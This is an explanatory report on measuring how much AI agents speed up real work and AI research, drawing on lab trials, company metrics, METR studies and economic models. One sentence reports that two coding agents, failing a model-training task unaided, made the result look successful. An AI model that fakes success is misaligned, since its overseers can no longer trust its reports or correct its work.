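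Kapoor and colleagues describe a polarised reaction to the compiler. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics compared it with what a competent compiler engineer would produce. These views are compatible, since the project is strong evidence that agents can work productively for weeks towards a precise goal, even though the compiler was not an acceptable replacement for GCC. Few people would have expected agents to manage such sustained work a couple of years earlier.

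These projects are also weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed, because the people who ran them usually wrote the reports, and failed attempts may never be published. Derrick Choi of OpenAI, for example, had an agent work for 25 hours on a design tool, which came to 35,000 lines of code. He describes how the agent planned and checked its work but hardly examines the quality of the finished tool, which nobody outside has evaluated.

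Whether an agent appears capable of a task can also depend on how much a person guides it. In March 2026, Dimitris Papailiopoulos and colleagues asked Claude Code and Codex to train an AI model to carry out calculations like a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents failed and found ways to make the result look successful. With human guidance, Claude Code trained a model that worked, even on calculations that were not in its training data.

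### Later CRUX trials

Kapoor and colleagues planned to extend CRUX to AI research, AI governance, complex software engineering and physical tasks. According to Princeton, the project has completed several experiments, with a new one proposed every one to two months. A trial of physical work would fill an important gap, since people did all the lifting and stacking in Project Vend and the iPhone app needed no physical work.

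*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a later trial in which agents tackled the main questions of unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

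## How much real AI research do AI systems complete?

AI companies' own researchers use agents throughout the day, so the companies have more data on agents doing research than any outside trial can collect. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

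### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI had described its method in September. Members of its research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure, gave the tasks to coding agents. Another AI agent judges whether each task succeeded, and tasks with uncertain outcomes are left out. OpenAI groups the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need. Its monthly chart omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

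Leaving out uncertain outcomes may raise the success rates, because agents tend to do well on the work whose outcomes are easiest to establish, such as getting a program to run or a test to pass.

The September figures also counted a task as a success if a person had stepped in along the way. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. The November figures count only unassisted completions and use an updated method, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so the two sets aren't directly comparable. If the same share of successes involved intervention under the new method, counting them would raise the March success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks to more than 26%, at least twice the unassisted rate.

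OpenAI's rate only approximates realised execution. A researcher may interrupt an agent because she has changed her mind, not because the agent has failed. On the other hand, the rate leaves out work that researchers never delegated, including whatever they expected an agent to get wrong.

OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system could have this capability and still complete only a small share of tasks without help. A month later, OpenAI's agents still failed or needed help with about two thirds of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

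### From monitoring to serving software

The success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. The table gives OpenAI's estimates of the success rate without human intervention from 1 August to 18 October. The estimates for technical questions and training environments come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Success rate |
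|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks.

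With differences this large, the average success rate can rise without any improvement in the models. If researchers delegated only two kinds of task, monitoring and serving code, and monitoring grew from 30% to 60% of the total, overall success would rise from 41% to 57%. OpenAI recorded notable growth in monitoring and technical help between January and August, and it warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the gain since March. But researchers were also delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the average. Comparing tasks of similar length removes only part of this problem, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect was larger.

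### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these data to argue that METR's time horizons greatly overstate what agents do in real work. Google DeepMind had published a similar chart, covering a single period, with its Gemini Argon model. From the two companies' data, Naam estimates 80% time horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

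He compares these figures with horizons predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on the index, so a newer model's score can be used to predict its horizon. The predicted horizon is roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the real figure, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times the real figure.

Naam accepts that steady doubling would soon make up for such a gap. If the horizon for real work doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow 33-fold in about 18 months. His case therefore depends on a second claim, that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

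The size of the gap depends on what we compare. The nine-hour figure is a prediction. The longest 80% horizon on Naam's version of METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Four hours is 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's, though Mythos Preview is older than the models OpenAI's researchers were using by October.

The human times also differ, because OpenAI estimated times for its own research work. Naam allows for specialists being up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a specialist, applying the full tenfold difference would reduce Naam's gaps from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4.

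The two measures also treat unclear instructions differently. METR gives agents tasks that people have prepared and checked, but a researcher may ask for something ambiguous or impossible. Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure upward to account for this and for faults in the tools. Any such adjustment is a guess about how many failures were the agent's fault, but Naam says this one doesn't change his main conclusions.

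His claim about growth can be tested by applying METR's formula to OpenAI's November figures. The table shows the results of fitting the formula's curve to the two success rates for each month. The fit treats every task in a band as having the band's middle length on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.8 hours for one band and 5.7 hours for the other.

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
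| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3-fold |

The implied 80% horizon for October agrees with Naam's, though he used an adjusted rate. The 80% horizon had hardly grown since March, while the 50% horizon had doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. At METR's rate, horizons would have grown nearly fourfold in the seven months from March to October, so the gap widened by a factor of about 3 at the 80% level but only about 1.5 at the 50% level.

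This estimate is crude because the curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks used to fit it. But it suggests that agents progressed much faster on long tasks than Naam's preferred measure shows, while remaining too unreliable to work unsupervised even on short ones. His data are good evidence that a METR horizon is not the length of job a researcher can delegate without supervision. They are weaker evidence that progress on real work has slowed, because the tasks changed along with the models.

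They also don't measure the value of assisted work. If an agent completes 90% of an experiment and a researcher corrects one setting, OpenAI's November measure records no unassisted success, even if the agent saved the researcher a day of work.

### Who supplies the ideas?

A research project also needs somebody to choose a question, decide which results to believe and recognise when an approach has failed. In the later CRUX trial, which Kirgis and colleagues published in July 2026, the original authors rejected the agents' results on both research questions. Two questions are too few to establish a success rate, and newer models might do better, but the trial shows that an agent can carry out every technical step without producing a finding that experts accept.

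OpenAI's researchers describe a similar division of labour. For GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with all the central ideas they named, while models helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

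These are recollections about a sample of ideas, and people may remember their own contributions better than a tool's. The change between the two models is still notable because they came out only about two and a half months apart. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. Interviewees also complained of "AI slop" and said agents lacked judgement about which research was worth doing.

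### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of all its AI research and development that its models lead. By its count, Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The measure weights each task by the time a person would need, and part of it relies on ratings that Claude produced.

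This 26% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 46%. OpenAI's figure is the share of the work researchers chose to delegate that agents completed without intervention. Anthropic's is a share of all its research and development, and it includes tasks that AI mostly completed, even under supervision. If researchers delegated half of their work, measured in hours, and agents completed 46% of that half without intervention, the agents would have completed 23% of all the work. The same agents could therefore produce both a 46% and a figure close to Anthropic's.

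Anthropic gives the example of Claude diagnosing, repairing and testing a broken data pipeline, then asking an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The engineer may want to keep that decision even if the repair is perfect. Her answer could still be counted as an intervention in a strict measure of work done without people.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Neither measure shows whether research as a whole is moving faster. METR investigated this at Anthropic from mid-August to late October 2026. It examined scores for unreleased models, computing and staffing data, spending on agents, code output and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

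The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to passages of METR's report quoted by the commentator Zvi, Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

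METR is confident that faster growth in the computation used to train models did not cause the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. On this estimate, progress without AI assistance would still have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, but it isn't sure, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data arrived.

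Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The report acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

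METR concluded that a public risk report Anthropic issued in August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This criticism makes it less likely that METR merely repeated what Anthropic wanted published, but it doesn't replace the missing evidence.

### Is the factor really two?

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Naam observes that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with its rivals. A company that is behind can sometimes improve quickly by adopting methods that others have shown to work. Zvi grants that, with public models alone, someone could argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. Including the unreleased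 models helps METR's case by making that explanation harder to sustain.

The choice of index also affects how fast AI appears to improve. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. If so, Anthropic's index would rise faster whenever the company concentrated on coding, even if its models' other skills improved at the same rate as before.

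OpenAI's results show a much smaller change, although its researchers also use agents heavily. Its internal index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 1.2 times the 14 points a year that Epoch has measured for the leading models since late 2024. This is a reason not to assume that a doubling at one company has happened across the industry, but it doesn't refute METR, because the two indices use different benchmarks and Epoch's period includes most of OpenAI's.

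The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Ruling out training compute still leaves other inputs, such as hiring more people or running more experiments. METR had staffing data and may have accounted for these inputs in the redacted analysis, but its investigation was not an experiment and could not compare Anthropic's research that year with the same research done without AI.

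METR's finding doesn't contradict Naam's. Even if the factor of two were reliable, it would only measure how fast models improve on benchmarks with clear answers, and Epoch's office work and the freelance projects show how much such scores can leave out.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Anthropic employees report much larger gains in their own work. In informal polls and interviews, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

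Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress would in fact require a speed-up of about this size. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour L and computing for experiments C. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

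rate of discovery ∝ √(L × C).

If C stays the same, doubling the rate requires four times the labour and tripling it requires nine times. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easier ones, which raises her estimate for today to about ten.

She calls the result very uncertain, and it depends strongly on METR's factor. Without the other adjustments, the same formula gives a labour speed-up of about 2 for a factor of 1.4 and 9 for a factor of 3. The agreement between her result of 10 and the employees' 12 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

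The employees' figure is also weak evidence by METR's own standard. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that it gave little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample, the framing of the questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

OpenAI asked 101 of its staff what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Having to give something up may discourage people from exaggerating. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the remaining 60% would have to be about 1.7 times as productive to match the full team's output. A team whose members were 12 times as productive with agents could lose more than 90% of its people and still produce as much. The answer suggests a real gain that is far below twelvefold, although the trade was hypothetical,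 colleagues do things that agents can't, and OpenAI's models are not Anthropic's.

### How partial work can speed up a researcher

METR was told that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, with fully autonomous work contributing less. Agents that complete few tasks unassisted can still help a researcher a lot, because even a failed attempt can save her time. Suppose a researcher has ten tasks that would each take her three hours, for a total of 30 hours. She gives them all to agents, which complete five without help, a rate close to OpenAI's 46%. The table shows how many hours she still has to work herself.

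| Briefing and checking each task | The five unfinished tasks | Her total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | She repairs each in 45 minutes | 6.25 hours | 4.8 times |
| 15 minutes | She redoes each from the start | 17.5 hours | 1.7 times |
| 90 minutes | She redoes each from the start | 30 hours | none |

The gain ranges from nothing to nearly fivefold, even though the completion rate is 50% in every row. The calculation assumes that she can do other work while the agents run. OpenAI's researchers seem to do this. More than two thirds of them averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once, and agents ran for a combined average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. That figure counts time when an agent is stuck the same as time when it is doing useful work. The agents are also expensive. At list prices, the median researcher's usage cost $2,400 a day in October,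 up from $1,500 in September.

The amount of code that Anthropic's staff add to its products and systems also points to a real speed-up. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. If coding had taken half of their time, making it instantaneous could at most have doubled the amount of code they produced, unless each piece of code also needed less other work. An eightfold rise would therefore require a reduction in that other work too.

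Kwa's inference assumes that code is no wordier than it was before 2025 and that each line is worth as much, and others at METR disagree with his modelling. A reader of Kwa's note on LessWrong suggests that teams may instead be testing many more ideas because code is easier to produce, while finding good ones about as often as before. In that case, much of the extra code would come from experiments that produce nothing useful.

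The time spent checking may matter most. OpenAI's researchers report that work which looks complete can contain errors that take substantial effort to fix, which would put their work towards the lower rows of the table. Monitoring a training run probably belongs near the top, since agents usually succeed at it alone and a false alarm is often quick to dismiss. A subtle fault in serving code could take longer to find than a person would have taken to write the code.

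## Why does faster individual work add less finished output?

The time people spend checking an agent's work doesn't shrink when the agent gets faster. Nor does the time they spend deciding what they want, or waiting for a payment company. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of such steps on a whole project. If a fraction f of the project's time goes on work that becomes s times as fast, the project as a whole speeds up by a factor of

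1 / ((1−f) + f/s).

Suppose a software project takes ten weeks, three of them spent writing code, and agents make the coding ten times as fast. Then f is 0.3 and s is 10. Coding now takes 0.3 weeks and the rest still takes seven, so the project takes 7.3 weeks and the speed-up is 1.37. Even if coding took no time, seven weeks would remain, so the speed-up can never exceed 10/7, or about 1.43. After the tenfold gain, coding is only 4% of the project, and eliminating it would save just another one and a half working days.

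The formula assumes that the other steps neither change nor overlap with the coding. If a lawyer needs the same three weeks to check a contract while the programmers work, faster coding may not bring the launch forward at all. If two of the other seven weeks are code review, and review takes 20% longer because agents write more code, the speed-up falls from 1.37 to 1.30. Agents may also shorten the review or the design work, which would make f larger and raise the limit.

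Amdahl's law describes how long one project takes from start to finish. A programmer who finishes coding early can begin the next project, so a firm may complete more projects a year even if each still takes over seven weeks. The step with the least capacity then limits how many it completes. If programmers now produce thirty projects a year but reviewers can handle only ten, the firm completes ten and the other twenty wait for review.

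### The weakest link

Economists have studied the same problem in factories and whole economies. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named his model after the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Making a product takes n tasks, and qᵢ is the share of the product's full value that survives task i on average. Leaving out machinery, expected output is

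n · B · q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ,

where B is output per worker when everyone performs perfectly. If each q is a probability of success, this is the formula for a chain of steps again, scaled by the value of the product.

Suppose a job has nine tasks with a q of 0.95 and one with a q of 0.3. The product keeps 19% of its value on average. Making the nine good tasks perfect raises this to 30%, while making only the bad one perfect raises it to 63%. Doing more work of the same quality doesn't make up for the bad task, because Kremer assumes that two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one.

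He also considers work done in stages. Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands. A mistake in a late stage wastes the earlier work, so the most reliable workers belong in the last stages. By the same reasoning, a firm might keep its best people on final checks even when agents do the earlier work well.

Kremer's model is about quality. For quantity, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use the formula

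Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Y is total output and Yᵢ is the output of task i. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily more of one input makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If every task but one had unlimited output, total output would equal the output of the remaining task.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) applies this idea to the stages of making software. Each input has a weight θ, the percentage by which output rises when that input increases by 1%. When σ is 0.5, the paper's formula is Amdahl's with θ in place of f. The table uses the paper's formula to show how output changes when an input with a weight of 0.3 increases and everything else stays the same.

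| Elasticity of substitution | Output after a tenfold increase | Output after an unlimited increase |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.00 times | 1.00 times |
| 0.25 | 1.13 times | 1.13 times |
| 0.5 | 1.37 times | 1.43 times |
| 1 | 2.00 times | no limit |
| 2 | 2.72 times | no limit |

The value of faster coding depends on how easily it can replace the work around it, such as review. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. When it is near zero, extra code adds almost no finished output without extra review. When it is above 1, extra code can make up for scarce review, for example when a programmer can generate a hundred versions and let reliable tests choose one.

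### Is the individual work faster?

These models assume that one step has become faster. METR tested this in a randomised trial from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks with AI took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had sped them up, according to *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026).

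The trial tested the tools of early 2025. That August, METR began a second trial, which covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

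METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because more developers declined to take part rather than work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more of them to decline. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

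Such choices can hide a large gain. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI would save 4% of the time on seven of them and 90% on the other three. If the developer withholds those three from the trial, the measured saving is 4%, although AI would save about 30% of the time across all ten.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were assigned to do them without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, found speed-ups from 5% to 25% depending on the context. It does little to correct for the tasks that developers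 withheld, since nobody timed them.

The choice of tasks may have affected the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls keeping important or daunting tasks out of the study, along with large, open-ended ones where AI might have helped more. The 19% slowdown is therefore best read as applying to well-defined tasks in mature projects.

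Time saved can also overstate the benefit. Some developers in the second trial said they had switched to tasks that suited AI, which may not have been the most valuable ones. METR's May 2026 survey (METR, 2026) therefore has separate questions about speed and the value of the work.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, to follow software through later stages. They compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a pull request is a proposal to add changes to a project's shared code.

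| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

The study's best-known result is that coding activity rose by up to 180% and releases by 30%. These figures are the sums of the two columns, with the coding figure also including the 34% more commits that came from agents working on their own. The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap because the study has no release estimate for those agents, which couldn't issue releases. Without their commits, coding activity rose by 145%, still almost five times as much as releases.

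Agents tend to write more lines of code for the same job, so lines of code are a poor measure of work. But the increase also shrinks from commits to pull requests and from pull requests to releases, where wordy code should matter less. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next. If code has a weight of 0.3, as in the earlier table, unlimited code would raise output by only 13%.

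The release estimate is less certain than the others. It covers only the small minority of developers who had issued a release in the weeks before adoption. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users, but the estimates for users of GitHub's and OpenAI's agents were close to zero. The effect also built up gradually, so a longer study might find a larger one.

People may also adopt a tool just as they enter a busy period. To check this, the researchers looked at developers who adopted Docker, a packaging tool without AI. Their commits rose by 23% in the long run. A busy period could therefore explain some of the AI effect, but not most of it.

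Released software can still fail to attract users. Across four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, the number of new apps rose from mid-2025 on three and changed little on the fourth. Total use of new apps in their first three months, estimated from ratings or downloads, did not rise on any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience.

The apps may be worse, or people may need time to discover them. Users also have limited time, so a thousand more apps may not lead to more use. Downloads are also a poor measure of projects with a single client. An agent that builds the potter a working stock list has delivered what she ordered, even though nobody else will use it. The study also leaves out much of the software made for businesses, including programs that companies build only for their own use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*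 (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found a large increase in code at a company that sells software to other businesses.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the technical chief of this company, which has several hundred engineers, set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By the company's own measure, which counts only merged pull requests and includes engineers with none, the number rose 2.31-fold.

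To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using the tools, relative to colleagues in the same month. Output rose by about 12% at first and kept growing with use. Their main estimate for April 2026 is a 1.46-fold gain. Two stricter methods gave smaller and less certain estimates, so it is clearer that AI raised output than by how much.

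The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the goal by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. AI tools raised output by 44% in newer code but by only 12% in code from before 2022, where the gain wasn't statistically significant. This is consistent with METR's first trial, in which developers worked on mature projects.

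Reviewers had more trouble keeping up. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many to review. The table shows how reviewing changed.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote comments on it | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
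| An AI tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number that people commented on grew to about 1.7 times, roughly in line with the growth in reviewers. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approving twice as many without commenting.

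Reviews also took about 20% longer, from the first human review to the final decision, for pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written, after adjusting for the author, the month and the size of the change. These pull requests drew 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision, so the extra time probably went to reading and discussion rather than extra corrections. The labelled changes may also have been harder in ways that the researchers couldn't measure.

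Before the surge, 90% of the pull requests that people commented on were merged within about 63 hours. That time rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times had recovered by then because people reviewed and commented on a much smaller share of pull requests.

Other studies find that AI-written code gets through review faster. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests in open-source projects were merged sooner on average than people's, although four of the five agents drew more comments. That study compared averages, and developers may give agents simpler tasks, as its discussion of Codex acknowledges. The study by He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, so its result is better evidence of how AI authorship affects review time, though only at one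 company.

Work may also go faster because nobody else checks it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests that people had written with AI in open-source projects received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, across 224 organisations working on AI, reviewers checked about 80% of merged changes without signs of AI use. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with such signs. This difference disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so it may come from a few very active people.

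### Decisions, conflicts and unwritten knowledge

Code review is easy to count because it leaves a record. Much of the other work on a project happens in conversation, and the data from He and colleagues don't include design discussions, meetings or mentoring.

Somebody first has to decide what to make. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices quickly, but people still choose which matrix to invert. Similarly, an agent can build three versions of a checkout page in an afternoon, but the company can't launch any of them if the sales, legal and design teams can't agree on which customers the page is for.

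The person giving the instructions also knows things that nobody has written down. The potter knows that her blue glaze fades in the dishwasher, and a friend who has worked in her studio would know it too. An agent that hasn't been told may describe all forty pieces as dishwasher-safe. She can either write out everything she knows about her glazes beforehand or read every page afterwards. Reading forty pages at three minutes each takes her two hours, twice as long as the agent took to write them.

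Code review is one way that knowledge of a program spreads through a team. A colleague who reads a change learns how that part of the program works. If an AI tool reviews the change instead, it may find the same faults, but no second person will understand the code if it breaks after its author has left.

Separate pieces of work also have to fit together. Roughly tripling the number of changes under way at once, from 10 to 31, raises the number of pairs that could conflict about tenfold, from 45 to 465, though most pairs will be unrelated. Agents can catch some conflicts by running tests, but others need a person to decide which change to revise or drop.

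### Automating the slow steps

A firm can change this by giving AI more of a project's steps. Amdahl's law shows why this may help more than making fast steps faster. If agents speed up 30% of a project a hundredfold, the whole project becomes 1.42 times as fast. If they speed up 60% of it only tenfold, it becomes 2.17 times as fast, and the same tenfold speedup on 90% makes it 5.3 times as fast.

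The company in He and colleagues' study did some of this by letting AI tools review most pull requests and, towards the end, approve some of them. It merged far more code without an obvious fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

These are weak tests of quality, because they can miss security holes, breakdowns and code that is hard to maintain. The maintainers in METR's study rejected much code that had passed its tests, often for reasons that wouldn't cause an immediate failure. But the results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. The AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or the human reviewers may have been catching little. In the second case, part of the bottleneck was human review that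 the company could drop with little loss of quality.

GitHub's Copilot reviewer has a smaller effect. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that pull requests that Copilot had reviewed were about 4.2% more likely to merge at any given moment than others still open. This slight gain in speed doesn't show whether the reviewer let through more faults.

Reorganising work can take years. People at one company compare AI to the computers that businesses bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only once firms had also changed their procedures and trained their staff. Their company needed ten months to reach its goal, even with unlimited tools and strong support from management. Its spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and the cost of tools per pull request rose more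 than tenfold. Anthropic, which has gone further, merged eight times as much code per day as a few years earlier, yet METR estimated that its overall progress had only about doubled in speed.

The long-run record supports automating more steps. Jones and Tonetti estimate that about 87% of US business productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did. The estimate is rough because the economists relied on ChatGPT to judge which tasks firms had automated and when, and their paper is still preliminary. But it fits their model, in which every task is essential and machines and people can replace each other within a task, so a slow step holds back output only until a machine can do it well and cheaply enough.

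The main dispute is how soon that will happen. Jones's fastest scenario has economic growth reaching 13% a year by 2040. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to one of his talks, predicts at least 30%, because its author expects automation to come earlier. Jones and Tonetti also assume a fixed set of tasks that people or machines must perform, but a real firm can sometimes drop a step. If the potter sells only through an established marketplace, she no longer needs her own payment account and may avoid the six-day check of her documents.

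## What limits do physical work, power and computing set?

A marketplace may skip checking the potter's documents, but her wet bowls still need days to dry before she can fire them, and they crack if she rushes the drying. She is also the only person who can make her bowls, and her one kiln holds forty pieces. A second kiln would double the number she can fire in a day, but someone has to build it, deliver it and connect it to the electricity supply.

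Each of these limits needs a different remedy. A hundred bowls dry in the same time as one, so a potter can start more bowls at once but can't have the first one sooner. Training an assistant or keeping the kiln full makes better use of scarce labor and equipment. A new kiln has to be paid for and delivered, and an AI agent that picks the right one in a minute shortens only the time spent choosing.

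### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how far language models can make up for a lack of laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little experience of biology, to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Participants had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five laboratory tasks, three of which formed a core sequence.

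Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). With so few completions, the trial can't show whether the models helped or harmed. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

The researchers then pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They hadn't planned this analysis, and the interval includes no effect. But the people with language models tended to get further. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers recorded, the share of people who reached the step was higher with language models than without.

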